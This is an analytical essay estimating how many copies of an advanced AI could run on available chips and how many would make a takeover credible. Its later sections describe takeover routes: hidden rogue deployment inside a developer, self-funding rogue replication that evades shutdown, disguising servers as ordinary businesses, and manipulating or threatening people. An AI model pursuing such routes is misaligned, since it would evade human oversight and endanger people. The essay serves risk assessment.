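All these rates depend on the assumption that an AI's token is as useful as a token of human thought. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person would need. But o3 used far more tokens than a person would need on visual puzzles, at $3,000 per attempt.

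### Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run, starting with how many tokens it could produce. OpenAI had around 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, enough for about 10^25 operations a day at realistic speeds. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI made a second estimate from usage. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for developers' use, that makes 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.

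At 240,000 tokens per workday, this supply would be enough to do the work of about 80 million people. Epoch AI doubted that human and AI tokens are worth the same, so it also looked at METR's software tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and the supply would be enough to do the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. On these tasks, GPT-5 used between 3 and 33 tokens for each token of human thought.

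Epoch AI's combined median estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. That median is close to the middle of the range from METR's tasks, so the thinking-speed method probably raised the upper end more than it moved the median.

The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do, and software tasks may be a poor guide to other tasks. Epoch AI also ignored how fast each copy runs. Long prompts could also lower the number of copies, because they reduce the number of tokens a chip can generate.

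### What agents use in a working day

Agents doing paid work provide more direct evidence, but their token counts are easy to misread. Online debate in 2026 about how much electricity AI workers would need began with an estimate of 140 million tokens per workday, with a range of 40 million to 1.3 billion. The central figure fell to between 10 and 15 million when participants looked at examples in *AI Value Capture*, where Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) compared their own research firm's token spending with the cost of human labour. Participants estimated by eye that eight hours of an analyst's work cost $7 to $30 in tokens from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, or 7 to 30 million tokens at about $1 per million. They still allowed for up to 100 million on work that is harder to split into parts.

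Most of those tokens take little computation. At each step, an agent sends the model the whole history of its task again. The provider keeps the model's record of text it has already read, known as a cache, and charges a tenth of the usual input price to reuse it. Nishball and colleagues report about 300 input tokens for every output token, with more than 90 percent of the input coming from the cache. At Opus 4.7's prices of $0.50 per million cached tokens, $5 for fresh input and $25 for output, the average price per million is roughly

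0.9 × $0.50 + 0.1 × $5 + $25 ÷ 300 ≈ $1.03

which is close to their own figure of $0.99.

A workday of 15 million tokens therefore contains about 13.5 million cached tokens, 1.5 million tokens of fresh input and only 50,000 of output. A person's inner speech, at 100 tokens a minute, would produce about as much as that output in a workday. Fresh input and output total 1.55 million tokens, well within Epoch AI's range for METR's tasks. If each cached token counts as a tenth of a fresh one, in line with its price, the total is 2.9 million. Much of the apparent gap between the two sets of estimates comes from counting reread text as new work.

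In caseymilkweed's post, an eight-hour agent run on RE-Bench research tasks averaged 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens, ten times the output in the analysts' example. But the eight hours are the agent's running time, and an agent may do more or less work in that time than a person would.

Token use per employee is a poor proxy for tokens per AI workday. Nishball and colleagues' firm uses just under 5 billion tokens a month for each employee, or about 240 million per working day. If an AI workday takes 15 million tokens, each employee is directing the equivalent of 16 AI workers. Token use per employee also changes quickly. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of the tokens OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling at that pace. This doesn't imply that the computing needed to replace a researcher doubles every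 month.

The amount of work a token represents also varies between models. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reports that the newer model used 37 percent more tokens per request across 483 user submissions. SemiAnalysis notes that Anthropic's Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus but needs fewer tokens per problem, which offsets much of the price difference.

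### One supply, many workforces

The table divides Epoch AI's figure of 19 trillion tokens a day by each estimate of the tokens one human-equivalent copy needs. The last two rows instead use the chips and operations that supply those tokens.

| Yardstick | One person's workday | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 33,000 tokens | 570 million |
| Inner speech at 100 tokens a minute | 48,000 tokens | 400 million |
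| Reading | 152,000 tokens | 125 million |
| Thinking at 380 words a minute | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Speech, writing and thought combined | 384,000 tokens | 49 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Analysts' agents, without cached tokens | 1.55 million tokens | 12 million |
| Analysts' agents, all tokens | 15 million tokens | 1.3 million |
| First estimate in the electricity debate | 140 million tokens | 140,000 |
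| caseymilkweed's rate | 4 hours of H100 time | 2.9 million |
| Carlsmith's brain estimate | 2.9 × 10^19 operations | 350,000 |

The largest count is more than 4,000 times the smallest, although the chips are the same in every row. The count for all of the analysts' tokens is too low, because it compares a supply of mostly fresh tokens with a workday that uses mostly cached ones. The count of 140,000 is probably too low for the same reason.

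Epoch AI gives a lower figure for the brain, about 100,000 workers, because it assumes that each simulated brain runs all day. A brain running for 24 hours does three workdays, which raises the count to 350,000. Epoch AI also says the brain figure is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only 70 times 100,000. Correcting for hours reduces the gap to about 20-fold.

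### Night shifts and faster copies

A person works about eight hours a day, five days a week, while chips can run all the time. One copy working at a person's pace fits 21 eight-hour workdays into a week, compared with the person's five, so it can replace about four employees. Forecasters who start from tokens per second need to correct for this, and many use a factor of three for the hours of the day alone. Epoch AI's method divides a full day's tokens by the tokens in a workday, so its figure of 7 million already includes the extra hours each day, and tripling it would count them twice. The method leaves out only weekends, and including them would add 40 percent.

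Speed can mislead in a similar way. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is 220 million a second, enough for 6.3 million copies writing 35 tokens a second each. Each copy would run about four times as fast as Epoch AI's human thinker, so they would match 26 million people thinking at any one moment, or 78 million people on eight-hour days. Apart from rounding, that is the 80 million in the table. The same chips can run only half as many copies at twice the speed, and total output may even fall, because fast replies require smaller batches.

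Speed helps with work that has to happen in sequence. If each step of a plan depends on the one before, a copy running at ten times human speed can finish ten days' work in one day, which ten copies at human speed cannot do.

Some companies count running time instead of output. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means agents ran for 24.8 hours for every eight hours a person worked. An agent might do a person's week of coding in one of those hours or spend it waiting for an experiment to finish.

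### Failed attempts and impossible tasks

An AI that fails half the time has to pay for its failures too. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the AI can recognise a failure and try again, then on average

computing per finished task = (computing per attempt + computing per check) ÷ p

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. At that rate, each success takes 2.2 attempts on average. If checking each attempt takes half as much computing as the attempt itself, each success takes 3.3 times the computing of a single attempt. The number of attempts depends on the task. The agents succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs, or 1.3 attempts per success, but at only 25 percent of complex inference-coding tasks, or four attempts per success.

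The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. But a 46 percent success rate could also mean that the agents always succeed at 46 percent of tasks and always fail at the rest, in which case no amount of computing would finish the other 54 percent. The truth is probably somewhere in between, so dividing by p understates the computing that harder tasks need.

Human help makes long tasks look easier for AI than they are. OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A rogue AI would have to use other copies of itself for that steering, which would take more compute, or trick people into providing it.

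Extra copies of an AI don't help with tasks it cannot do at all. Suppose a project takes 1,000 workdays and an AI can do 90 percent of it. People still have to do the other 100 workdays, whether there are a thousand copies of the AI or a billion. Epoch AI's 7 million workers could therefore fail at a project that a small company of people would finish.

### Which yardstick fits a takeover?

For takeover questions, the most useful measure is the chip time an AI needs to finish work that would take an expert an hour, including retries and checks. It gives c directly, without assuming anything about how fast people think. The brain estimate is less useful here because it mainly helps estimate how far c could eventually fall.

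Chip time also reflects how efficiently a model is run, which token counts do not. Nishball and colleagues report that an Nvidia B300 chip running DeepSeek's R1 can produce about 1,000 tokens a second with basic software and about 14,000 with three optimisations. A workday's worth of tokens could therefore take about 14 times as much chip time at a company without those optimisations as at one with them.

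By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents could do the work of seven million people. The chips supply 11.5 million H100-hours a day, and the workers would complete 56 million hours of work, so each hour of work takes about 0.2 H100-hours. METR's tasks give a range of 0.06 to 0.6, which puts caseymilkweed's half-hour near the top. If only 46 percent of attempts succeed, the range rises to 0.13 to 1.3 before any checking. At 25 percent, it is 0.24 to 2.4.

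The same tasks should take less computing now than GPT-5 needed in 2025, but much of the work in a takeover would be harder to check. METR can score its tasks soon after an agent finishes. An AI trying to deceive a government might not learn for months whether it had succeeded, and might not get a second attempt if it failed.

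## How many copies do forecasts expect, and how fast does the number grow?

Forecasts of how many copies of an advanced AI could run at once range from one to 3 trillion. Most forecasters calculate how many copies of a model could run on the chips that trained it.

### How Davidson reached 300,000 copies of GPT-4

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, did this for GPT-4 in 2023. He put its training at 3 × 10^25 operations over 115 days. Using a rule of thumb for how developers divide training compute between a model's size and the amount of text it reads, he inferred that GPT-4 had about 500 billion parameters. The rest is arithmetic:

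3 × 10^25 operations ÷ 115 days ≈ 3 × 10^18 operations a second

2 operations × 500 billion parameters = 10^12 operations per token

3 × 10^18 ÷ 10^12 = 3 million tokens a second

3 million ÷ 10 tokens a second per copy = 300,000 copies

Several of these inputs are rough estimates. In an interview, Davidson said each copy runs at ten words a second, or about 13 tokens, which would mean 225,000 copies. GPT-4 reportedly has 1.76 trillion parameters and uses perhaps a tenth of them for each token, which would raise the count to about 850,000. Chips also tend to run further below their top speed when generating text than when training, which would lower the count. These corrections probably don't change the result by a factor of more than a few.

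The model's size turns out not to matter. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. If P is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, t the training time in seconds and v the tokens each copy writes per second, then

copies = (6 × P × D ÷ t) ÷ (2 × P × v) = 3 × D ÷ (t × v)

The number of parameters, P, cancels out because a larger model takes more compute to run, but its developer also needed proportionally more chips to train it in the same time. Davidson assumed that each new GPT generation would have ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training text as the last. Only the extra text raises his count, to 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

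### Forecasts for human-level AI

Karnofsky's several hundred million copies come from the same kind of division, apparently using the human brain's computation as the amount each copy needs. Davidson's own figures for human-level AI go much higher. In one scenario from his 2023 report on AI takeoff, training the first AGI takes 10^36 operations, and people use the same amount that year to run copies at 10^16 operations per second each. That would support 3 trillion copies, but the scenario assumes a training run more than 30 billion times the size of GPT-4's.

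In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AGI by about 2027 and thought developers' chips could then run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. He assumed that the best models would keep costing about the same per token. For example, if a new model has 10,000 times the effective training compute of an old one, 100-fold from more chips and 100-fold from better algorithms, model size grows with the square root of the total, or 100-fold. The algorithmic savings then cancel the extra cost of running the larger model. GPT-4 did cost less per token in 2024 than GPT-3 had at launch. However, the price per task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, so it can change even if the price per token stays flat.

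Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that the chips used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expected clusters of that size by about 2027. He based the speed on how quickly models read and write a page. If the copies also did as much useful work per token as people, they would do the work of tens or hundreds of millions of people.

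A project from an AI safety course reviewed several of these forecasts and added five methods of its own. For 2030, it assumed a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations over 100 days, which implies that the chips together perform about 2.3 × 10^22 operations a second.

- **Fixed ratio.** Compute per token grows in proportion to training compute, starting from GPT-3.
- **Flat cost.** Compute per token never rises. The project started from an estimate that OpenAI was writing 9 million tokens a second in 2024 and scaled it up with training compute.
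- **Brain.** Each copy needs 10^15 operations a second, Carlsmith's figure.
- **Chips.** One leading company has 102 million H100-equivalents and runs a model 100 times the size of GPT-4.
- **Adjusted.** The AI needs between 10 and 100,000 times as many tokens as a person for the same work, which reduces the other four counts accordingly.

The most detailed forecast of chips is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. It estimates how many copies the leading AI company would run to automate its own research.

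| Forecast | Date | Chips assumed | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2023 | GPT-4's training chips | Copy writing 10 tokens a second | 300,000 |
| Karnofsky | First human-level AI | Chips that trained it | Copy running for a year | Several hundred million |
| Aschenbrenner | About 2027 | Developers' inference chips | Human-equivalent | Perhaps 100 million |
| Amodei | About 2027 | Chips that trained the AI | Copy at 10 to 100 times human speed | Millions |
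| Course project, fixed ratio | 2030 | Chips from one training run | Copy writing 1.2 to 13.3 tokens a second | 7,800 to 90,000 |
| Course project, flat cost | 2030 | Chips from one training run | Copy writing 13.3 tokens a second | 6.1 billion |
| Course project, brain | 2030 | Chips from one training run | Copy using 10^15 operations a second | 22 million |
| Course project, chips | 2030 | 102 million H100-equivalents | Copy writing 1.2 to 13.3 tokens a second | 20 to 225 million |
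| Course project, adjusted | 2030 | As in the other four methods | Human-equivalent after extra tokens | 1 to 611 million |
| Dean | 2027 | 6% of one company's chips | Copy at roughly 17 to 32 times human speed | 300,000 to 600,000 |

At the same writing speed, the flat-cost count is almost 800,000 times the fixed-ratio count, although both use the same chips. The fixed-ratio method is hard to defend because it implies that a model with 10,000 times the training compute needs 10,000 times as much compute per token. The usual square-root rule relating training compute to model size implies only about 100 times. The project team also liked this method least. The flat-cost count is too high if algorithmic savings don't keep up with model size. With no algorithmic savings, the square-root rule would cut that count from 6.1 billion to about 64 million, close to the results from brains and chips.

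The team's overall averages are less useful because they combine estimates for different years between 2025 and 2035, so they don't describe any particular year. The average was 2.8 billion copies, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest estimates. The team then multiplied by 24 to account for AIs that never sleep, several developers, and training chips switched to inference, which raised the averages to 67 billion and 1.5 billion.

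One commenter on the project questioned whether copies are the right thing to count, because the first AI to transform the economy might need many copies working together to reach human-level results. If it took 1,000 copies to match one expert, 22 million copies would be equivalent to 22,000 experts.

### Fewer copies, but much faster ones

Dean's count looks small because the copies are fast and use few of the company's chips. Dean forecasts 300,000 copies each generating 230 tokens a second in the first quarter of 2027, and 600,000 each generating 430 by the fourth. If human thought runs at ten words a second, as Dean assumes, the copies would match about 5 million people thinking at once at the start of the year and 19 million at the end.

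Dean's summary instead puts the figure for the end of 2027 at about 1 million copies running at 50 times human speed, also on 6 percent of the company's computing. That would match 50 million people, 2.6 times the number implied by the detailed table. Dean doesn't explain the difference. The table is the better guide because it sets out the chips and model sizes behind each count.

Running copies this fast reduces their total output. Dean imagines 1,000 specialised inference chips, each with the computing power of 100 H100s, running a model with 10 trillion parameters. With large batches, they could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or about 20 million tokens a second in total. With small batches and each instance spread over ten chips, they could run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is then 30 times faster, but total output falls by about 93 percent. The larger count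 assumes that each copy has only 20,000 tokens of text in memory on average. Agents on long projects often need several times that, so fewer would fit.

The 6 percent is Dean's guess at how much of its computing the company would choose to spend on running copies. He expected the company to have more research labour than it could use and to spend 35 percent of its computing on experiments by the end of 2027. If it used all its computing to run copies instead, it could run up to about 10 million, though probably fewer, because the 6 percent is mostly on chips designed for inference. An AI that had taken control of the company might do that.

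### How the forecasts have done so far

The chip forecasts have held up well. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million. Dean's forecast was somewhat too high if only chips already running in data centres count. He also expected the leading company's computing to grow 3.4-fold a year from about 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, which implies 1.6 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is close to that, at 1.7 million.

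Dean's later projections may be too low for the world as a whole. He projected 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027, growth of about 2.25-fold a year from early 2025. The actual stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, which would bring it to around 60 million by the end of that year. Dean projected that the leading company would have 15 to 20 million by the end of 2027. OpenAI internally forecasts a data-centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, and chips keep getting more efficient at the recent rate, OpenAI would have about 19 million H100-equivalents, which is within Dean's range.

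Davidson's forecast of 3 million copies of GPT-5 was too low. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total in October 2025 was 220 million tokens a second, enough for 22 million copies at the 10 tokens a second he assumed for each. OpenAI had many more chips than his method counts, and GPT-5 was much smaller than he assumed. His tenfold rule implied that GPT-5 would need 10 trillion operations per token, while Epoch AI estimates 100 to 600 billion.

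The course project's estimates for 2025 were also low. Its flat-cost method gave 7.8 million copies, while OpenAI's tokens would have supported about 16 million at the same speed. Its brain method gave 28,000, while OpenAI's inference chips could have run about 116,000. Both methods estimate a developer's computing power from a single training run, and OpenAI had about four times the estimated amount for inference alone.

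These checks cover how many copies could run. The best evidence on how many copies developers actually use for long tasks comes from OpenAI's September 2026 report on its own research. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, or about one agent running around the clock for each researcher at work that day. According to Tunguz (2026), the typical researcher ran four agents in parallel. Four agents running for about six hours each would account for the total.

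On these figures, an organisation with 3,000 researchers would have about 3,000 agents running at any moment. Dean's forecast for early 2027 is 100 times higher, and the copies in it run faster. Dean was describing a company whose AI already outperforms every human programmer, so the gap reflects limits on what OpenAI's agents could usefully do more than a shortage of chips.

But the number of agents is rising quickly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents still worked fewer hours than people in June. Agent time therefore more than tripled relative to human time in two and a half months at most. The median researcher's daily use, at public prices, rose from $14 in late March to more than $600 in mid-August, and the top tenth of researchers used over $7,000 a day. Growth this fast must have come largely from OpenAI giving its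 agents a larger share of the computing power it already had, since new chips and better efficiency can't account for most of it. OpenAI can keep doing this only until research agents have all the chips it is willing to spare.

### Does the number of copies grow 25-fold a year?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of growth. It calculates that inference at a given level of ability becomes ten times more efficient each year, while the compute available for inference grows 2.5-fold. Together, these mean the "AI population" could grow 25-fold a year.

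The tenfold figure is a fall in price. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and by early 2025 a small Llama model with a better MMLU score cost about $0.04. The 2.5-fold figure is growth in the chips' total computing power. The two quantities overlap:

fall in price = algorithmic efficiency × hardware price-performance × fall in profit margins

growth in computing = growth in spending × hardware price-performance

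Multiplying the two rates counts better hardware twice. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year. Dividing the tenfold fall by 1.35 to remove that improvement leaves 7.4, so the number of copies grows 18.5-fold a year. Double counting therefore explains less than half of the gap between 25 and 10.

Profit margins and the choice of models explain more. GPT-3.5 had 175 billion parameters and the Llama model 8 billion, so the computation per token fell 22-fold while the price fell 500-fold. If a 500-fold fall is tenfold a year, a 22-fold fall over the same period is about threefold a year. Better serving software would add to that, but cheaper chips and thinner margins also account for part of the remaining price drop. The comparison uses a single exam, which can overstate the saving.

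MacAskill and Moorhouse support the tenfold figure with a second argument. Effective training compute, which combines more chips with better algorithms, grows more than tenfold a year, and they write that each doubling of it roughly halves the compute needed for inference. But in their footnote on language models, they use a weaker relation, in which effective training compute must quadruple to halve inference compute. Under that relation, a tenfold increase in effective training compute reduces the compute needed for inference by a factor of 3.2, the square root of ten. If the available compute also grows 2.5-fold a year, the number of copies would grow eightfold a year.

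Combining separate measurements gives a similar figure. Epoch AI estimates that chip capacity for a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. With a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, the number of copies would grow about tenfold a year.

| Calculation | Yearly growth in computing | Yearly efficiency gain | Yearly growth in copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 2.5 | 10 | 25 |
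| The same, counting hardware once | 2.5 | 7.4 | 18.5 |
| The same, with the square-root relation | 2.5 | 3.2 | 8 |
| Epoch AI's capacity trend and threefold efficiency | 3.4 | 3 | 10 |
| The same trend and Tadepalli's central efficiency estimate | 3.4 | 2.5 | 8.5 |

Tadepalli's range for efficiency growth is still wide, from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year (0.42 to 2.02 in natural logarithms). With 3.4-fold growth in capacity, the number of copies would grow 5-fold to 26-fold a year. The original 25-fold figure is possible, but only at the very top of that range.

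MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention a higher rate, 75-fold a year, which includes a threefold gain from better prompting, tools and other improvements made after the main training. This rate is a poor measure of growth in the number of copies, because many of those improvements make the model use more computing for each task. They make each copy more capable but can reduce the number of copies that fit on the same chips.

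The difference between 25-fold and tenfold annual growth has only a modest effect on timing. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with 100,000 AI researchers as able as human experts, and put the number of human researchers at about ten million. The AIs would match that number in 17 months at 25-fold growth and in two years at tenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a conservative scenario, in which training runs have stopped growing and AI research effort grows only fivefold a year. Matching ten million would then take almost three years.

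The number of copies a single developer can run can grow faster than the world total for a time. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year through 2025. If efficiency also tripled each year, the number of copies it could run would grow 12-fold a year. OpenAI's computing growth would have to slow to the pace of world chip production once the leading developers had taken most of the supply.

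### Would AIs soon run on most of the world's chips?

The course project counted only the chips that one developer had used for training. The team reasoned that rival companies would hold most other chips and that a government would keep an AGI on secure hardware. Byrnes objected in the comments that, in many situations, the relevant number is how many copies could run on most of the world's chips. The AI might escape and copy itself, someone might steal or leak the model, or other developers might build their own.

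Even without any of this, he argued, the developer could rent more chips. If its AI can do any remote job, the developer earns more from an hour of computing than any other customer can, so it can outbid them all and spend the profits on more chips. If two companies have such an AI, they bid against each other, and the cloud provider's chips run AGI whichever company wins.

The team replied that the AI might stay on its developer's chips for a substantial period. Progress might stall near human level, and a barely general AI would be less able to escape than a superintelligent one. Governments might halt development, or a war might cut off the supply of chips. The team expected only a few developers near the frontier, which would multiply the number of copies by two or three. Another commenter added that cloud providers have contracts with existing customers, and new customers would need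 time to decide to buy the AI's services.

Byrnes answered that most of these events would delay the next model but wouldn't stop anyone from running the current one. For example, a war that halted chip production would leave existing chips in place. He accepted that there might be a short period of confinement, but doubted that the developer would use it to make the world safe from later AIs.

Events since then support Byrnes's view of the direction and the team's view of the pace. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that its spending on computing was set to double to about $6 billion the next quarter. Anthropic also rented a data centre from xAI, a direct competitor. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic together had only 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. If their computing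 grows fourfold a year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. An AI that could do any remote job would probably speed this up, but existing contracts would still slow the first purchases.

Theft and imitation could increase the number of copies faster. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months, so many other groups could soon run a similar AI on chips they already control, without having to outbid anyone. But those copies might belong to thousands of unconnected users, in which case they would threaten people less than the same number working together.

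Much of the disagreement over the number of copies arises because some estimates count only the chips used for one training run. For 2025, the project's method implies that those chips perform 2.8 × 10^19 operations a second. The world's operating AI chips, at 40 percent of their rated speed, could perform about 200 times as many. At tenfold growth a year, the number of copies on one training run's chips would take 28 months to increase 200-fold. But OpenAI's whole fleet already made up about a seventh to a ninth of the world total, and the same growth would make up that difference in less than a year.

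## How many copies would make a takeover credible?

A large number of copies is dangerous only if that many could take power. The number needed depends on the AI's strategy, how capable each copy is and how strong the opposition is. Nobody can measure it before an attempt, so writers on the subject estimate it by comparing copies with human groups, from a small team of planners to a country's workforce. Their estimates range from one copy to tens of millions.

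### Karnofsky's population argument

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky compares copies with the whole of humanity. His figure of several hundred million copies assumes that the first human-level AI takes 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The computing that trained it could then run it for

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

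which is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. By Karnofsky's comparison, that is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He expects the number to reach billions as the AIs earn money for more chips and make their own software more efficient.

The starting number of copies depends heavily on both assumptions. Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 operations a second for a human brain would cut the number to 30 million. If the training run also used only 2 × 10^29 operations, as the AI safety course project assumed for 2030, about 6 million copies could run for a year.

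Karnofsky concludes that AIs with human-like skills would threaten civilisation if their population were comparable to humanity's. A far smaller population may also be enough. People have seized states with far fewer followers than the state had soldiers, because most officials and soldiers obeyed whoever seemed to be in charge. Hundreds of millions of copies is therefore better read as an upper estimate of how many an AI of roughly human ability would need.

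In Karnofsky's own account, a takeover might begin with far fewer copies. People can switch off data centres, so he expects hostile AIs to behave well until they control property where they can run servers safely. They might persuade or threaten people into renting it for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work. A small team could do either. Large numbers matter more afterwards, when the AIs have to develop weapons, build robots and hold off armies.

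### One system far more able than people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a route to takeover in which the number of copies hardly matters. As Karnofsky summarises it, a single AI with "cognitive superpowers" improves its own design, hacks into computers around the world, manipulates people, makes a fortune and develops weapons that can overpower armies. It also plans well enough not to try anything that people could detect and stop.

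Byrnes sets a lower threshold for catastrophic harm. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that one or a few AIs able to do innovative science at von Neumann's level could probably arrange the release of a new pandemic. He thinks the AI's absolute ability matters more here than whether other people have better AI, because those people may never use it to make the world resilient. But causing such harm is different from taking control, and an AI that depends on people to run its power stations would be destroying its own support.

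Compute scarcity gives little protection against a single system of this kind. Even if it needed 10,000 H100-equivalents to run, that would be only 0.6 percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. A hundred such systems would take almost 60 percent, so a shortage might limit a team of them.

The case for one system being enough is theoretical, since nobody has built an AI of this kind. A brilliant planner would still have to wait for experiments, construction and people's decisions, and no one knows how much of that delay better planning could offset. If it could offset only part of it, even a very capable AI would need multiple copies of itself or people working for it.

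### A workforce the size of an AI laboratory

An AI of roughly expert ability could start by helping to build a more able successor that shares its aims, instead of trying to overpower anyone. The relevant comparison for the number of copies is then the research staff of a leading AI company, which is thousands of people.

In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes a test for when AI could replace such a staff. She would consider research at the leading company fully automated by AI if the company could fire all its technical staff and its rate of progress would fall by less than 25 percent. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper expect that a company with such an AI could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold and perhaps develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

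For a company with 3,000 researchers, a 100,000-fold increase means 300 million copies, which matches Karnofsky's figure. At half an H100 per copy, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have run 3.4 million copies, an increase of about 1,100-fold. But a dangerous AI would not need that large an increase. Three thousand copies, enough to match the original staff, would use 1,500 H100-equivalents, or less than 0.1 percent of the fleet.

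The copies would also need chips for experiments and training, which take far more computing than running the copies does. A rogue AI on a few thousand rented chips could not train a leading model. To do so, it would have to work inside a developer, either openly as part of the automated research staff or through copies it runs there in secret, known as a rogue deployment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of that risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

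In the open version of this route, the developer itself runs as many copies as a takeover would need. OpenAI's agents already work more hours than its researchers. Whether they could threaten anyone depends on their ability to steer the research unnoticed, and a chip shortage doesn't prevent that.

### Copies that pay for more copies

An AI running outside a developer's systems would have to find its own chips. In the threat model METR calls rogue replication, AI agents outside anyone's control earn or steal money, spend it on chips, run more copies of themselves and evade attempts to shut them down.

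Karnofsky describes something similar for a cautious world in which people run human-level AI on only a tiny share of their chips. That would leave plenty of computing power idle or available to rent, which he says Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI could break into enough servers to run a few copies, recruit some human allies and start making money. From outside, this might look like a group of people renting servers for a trading business. Keeping the number of AIs low would therefore offer little protection if one escaped.

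Suppose the copies earn twice their running costs each month and spend it all on running more copies the next month. Ten copies would become about 10,000 in ten months and more than a million in 17.

Long before then, the AI would reach the limit of what it could earn and rent without attracting attention. At November's rental prices, 10,000 copies would cost about $136 million a year, which it might split among many ordinary-looking customer accounts. A million copies would cost $13.6 billion a year, and a customer of that size would struggle to stay anonymous.

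Surviving is also much easier than taking over. Even if governments failed to shut down every hidden copy of an AI with human-level skills, the surviving copies might be too weak to threaten a government. To threaten one, they would probably need much greater ability, far more chips or an existing role in an important institution such as the armed forces.

If the copies had to contend openly with a state, the natural comparison would be with the state's own skilled workers. Karnofsky's figures imply that the US armed forces have fewer than 3 million people, including reserves. Three million copies would need 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is almost all of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 and roughly a tenth of the AI chips then running in the world. A state also relies on engineers, officials and arms makers, so a plausible range is 1 to 10 million copies. Compute scarcity makes this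 route much harder than the others, at least for an AI that has to hide.

### Running chips and power without people

AIs that killed everyone would have to do all the physical work that keeps them running. Cotra, also in Planned Obsolescence, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after everyone had died. It would have to maintain power stations, mine quartz, turn it into chips and build data centres to hold them.

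Cotra argues that AIs must be self-sufficient before they can wipe out humanity without destroying themselves. But they could take control earlier and make people do the physical work, so a takeover that keeps humans alive could require far fewer copies than one that ends in extinction.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates the numbers with Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics. She thinks a reasonably large AI civilisation would need millions of bodies, nearly all of them robots, and suggests that only thousands would have to be human. Lee thinks it would need far more people, probably tens of millions, though he is unsure and allows for anything from millions to hundreds of millions. His reason is that the jobs robots cannot finish are scattered around the world. If a robot can do 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there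 to do the rest.

Lee also doubts that AIs would have the necessary knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this work because automating it is profitable, and that very capable AIs could work out the rest by experiment. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

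Robots would probably be scarcer than chips. Cotra says manufacturers currently make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. If they made 10,000 in the first year and doubled production every year, the total would pass a million after seven years and 10 million after ten. At half an H100 each, 10 million copies would need 5 million H100-equivalents, less than half the number running at the end of 2025.

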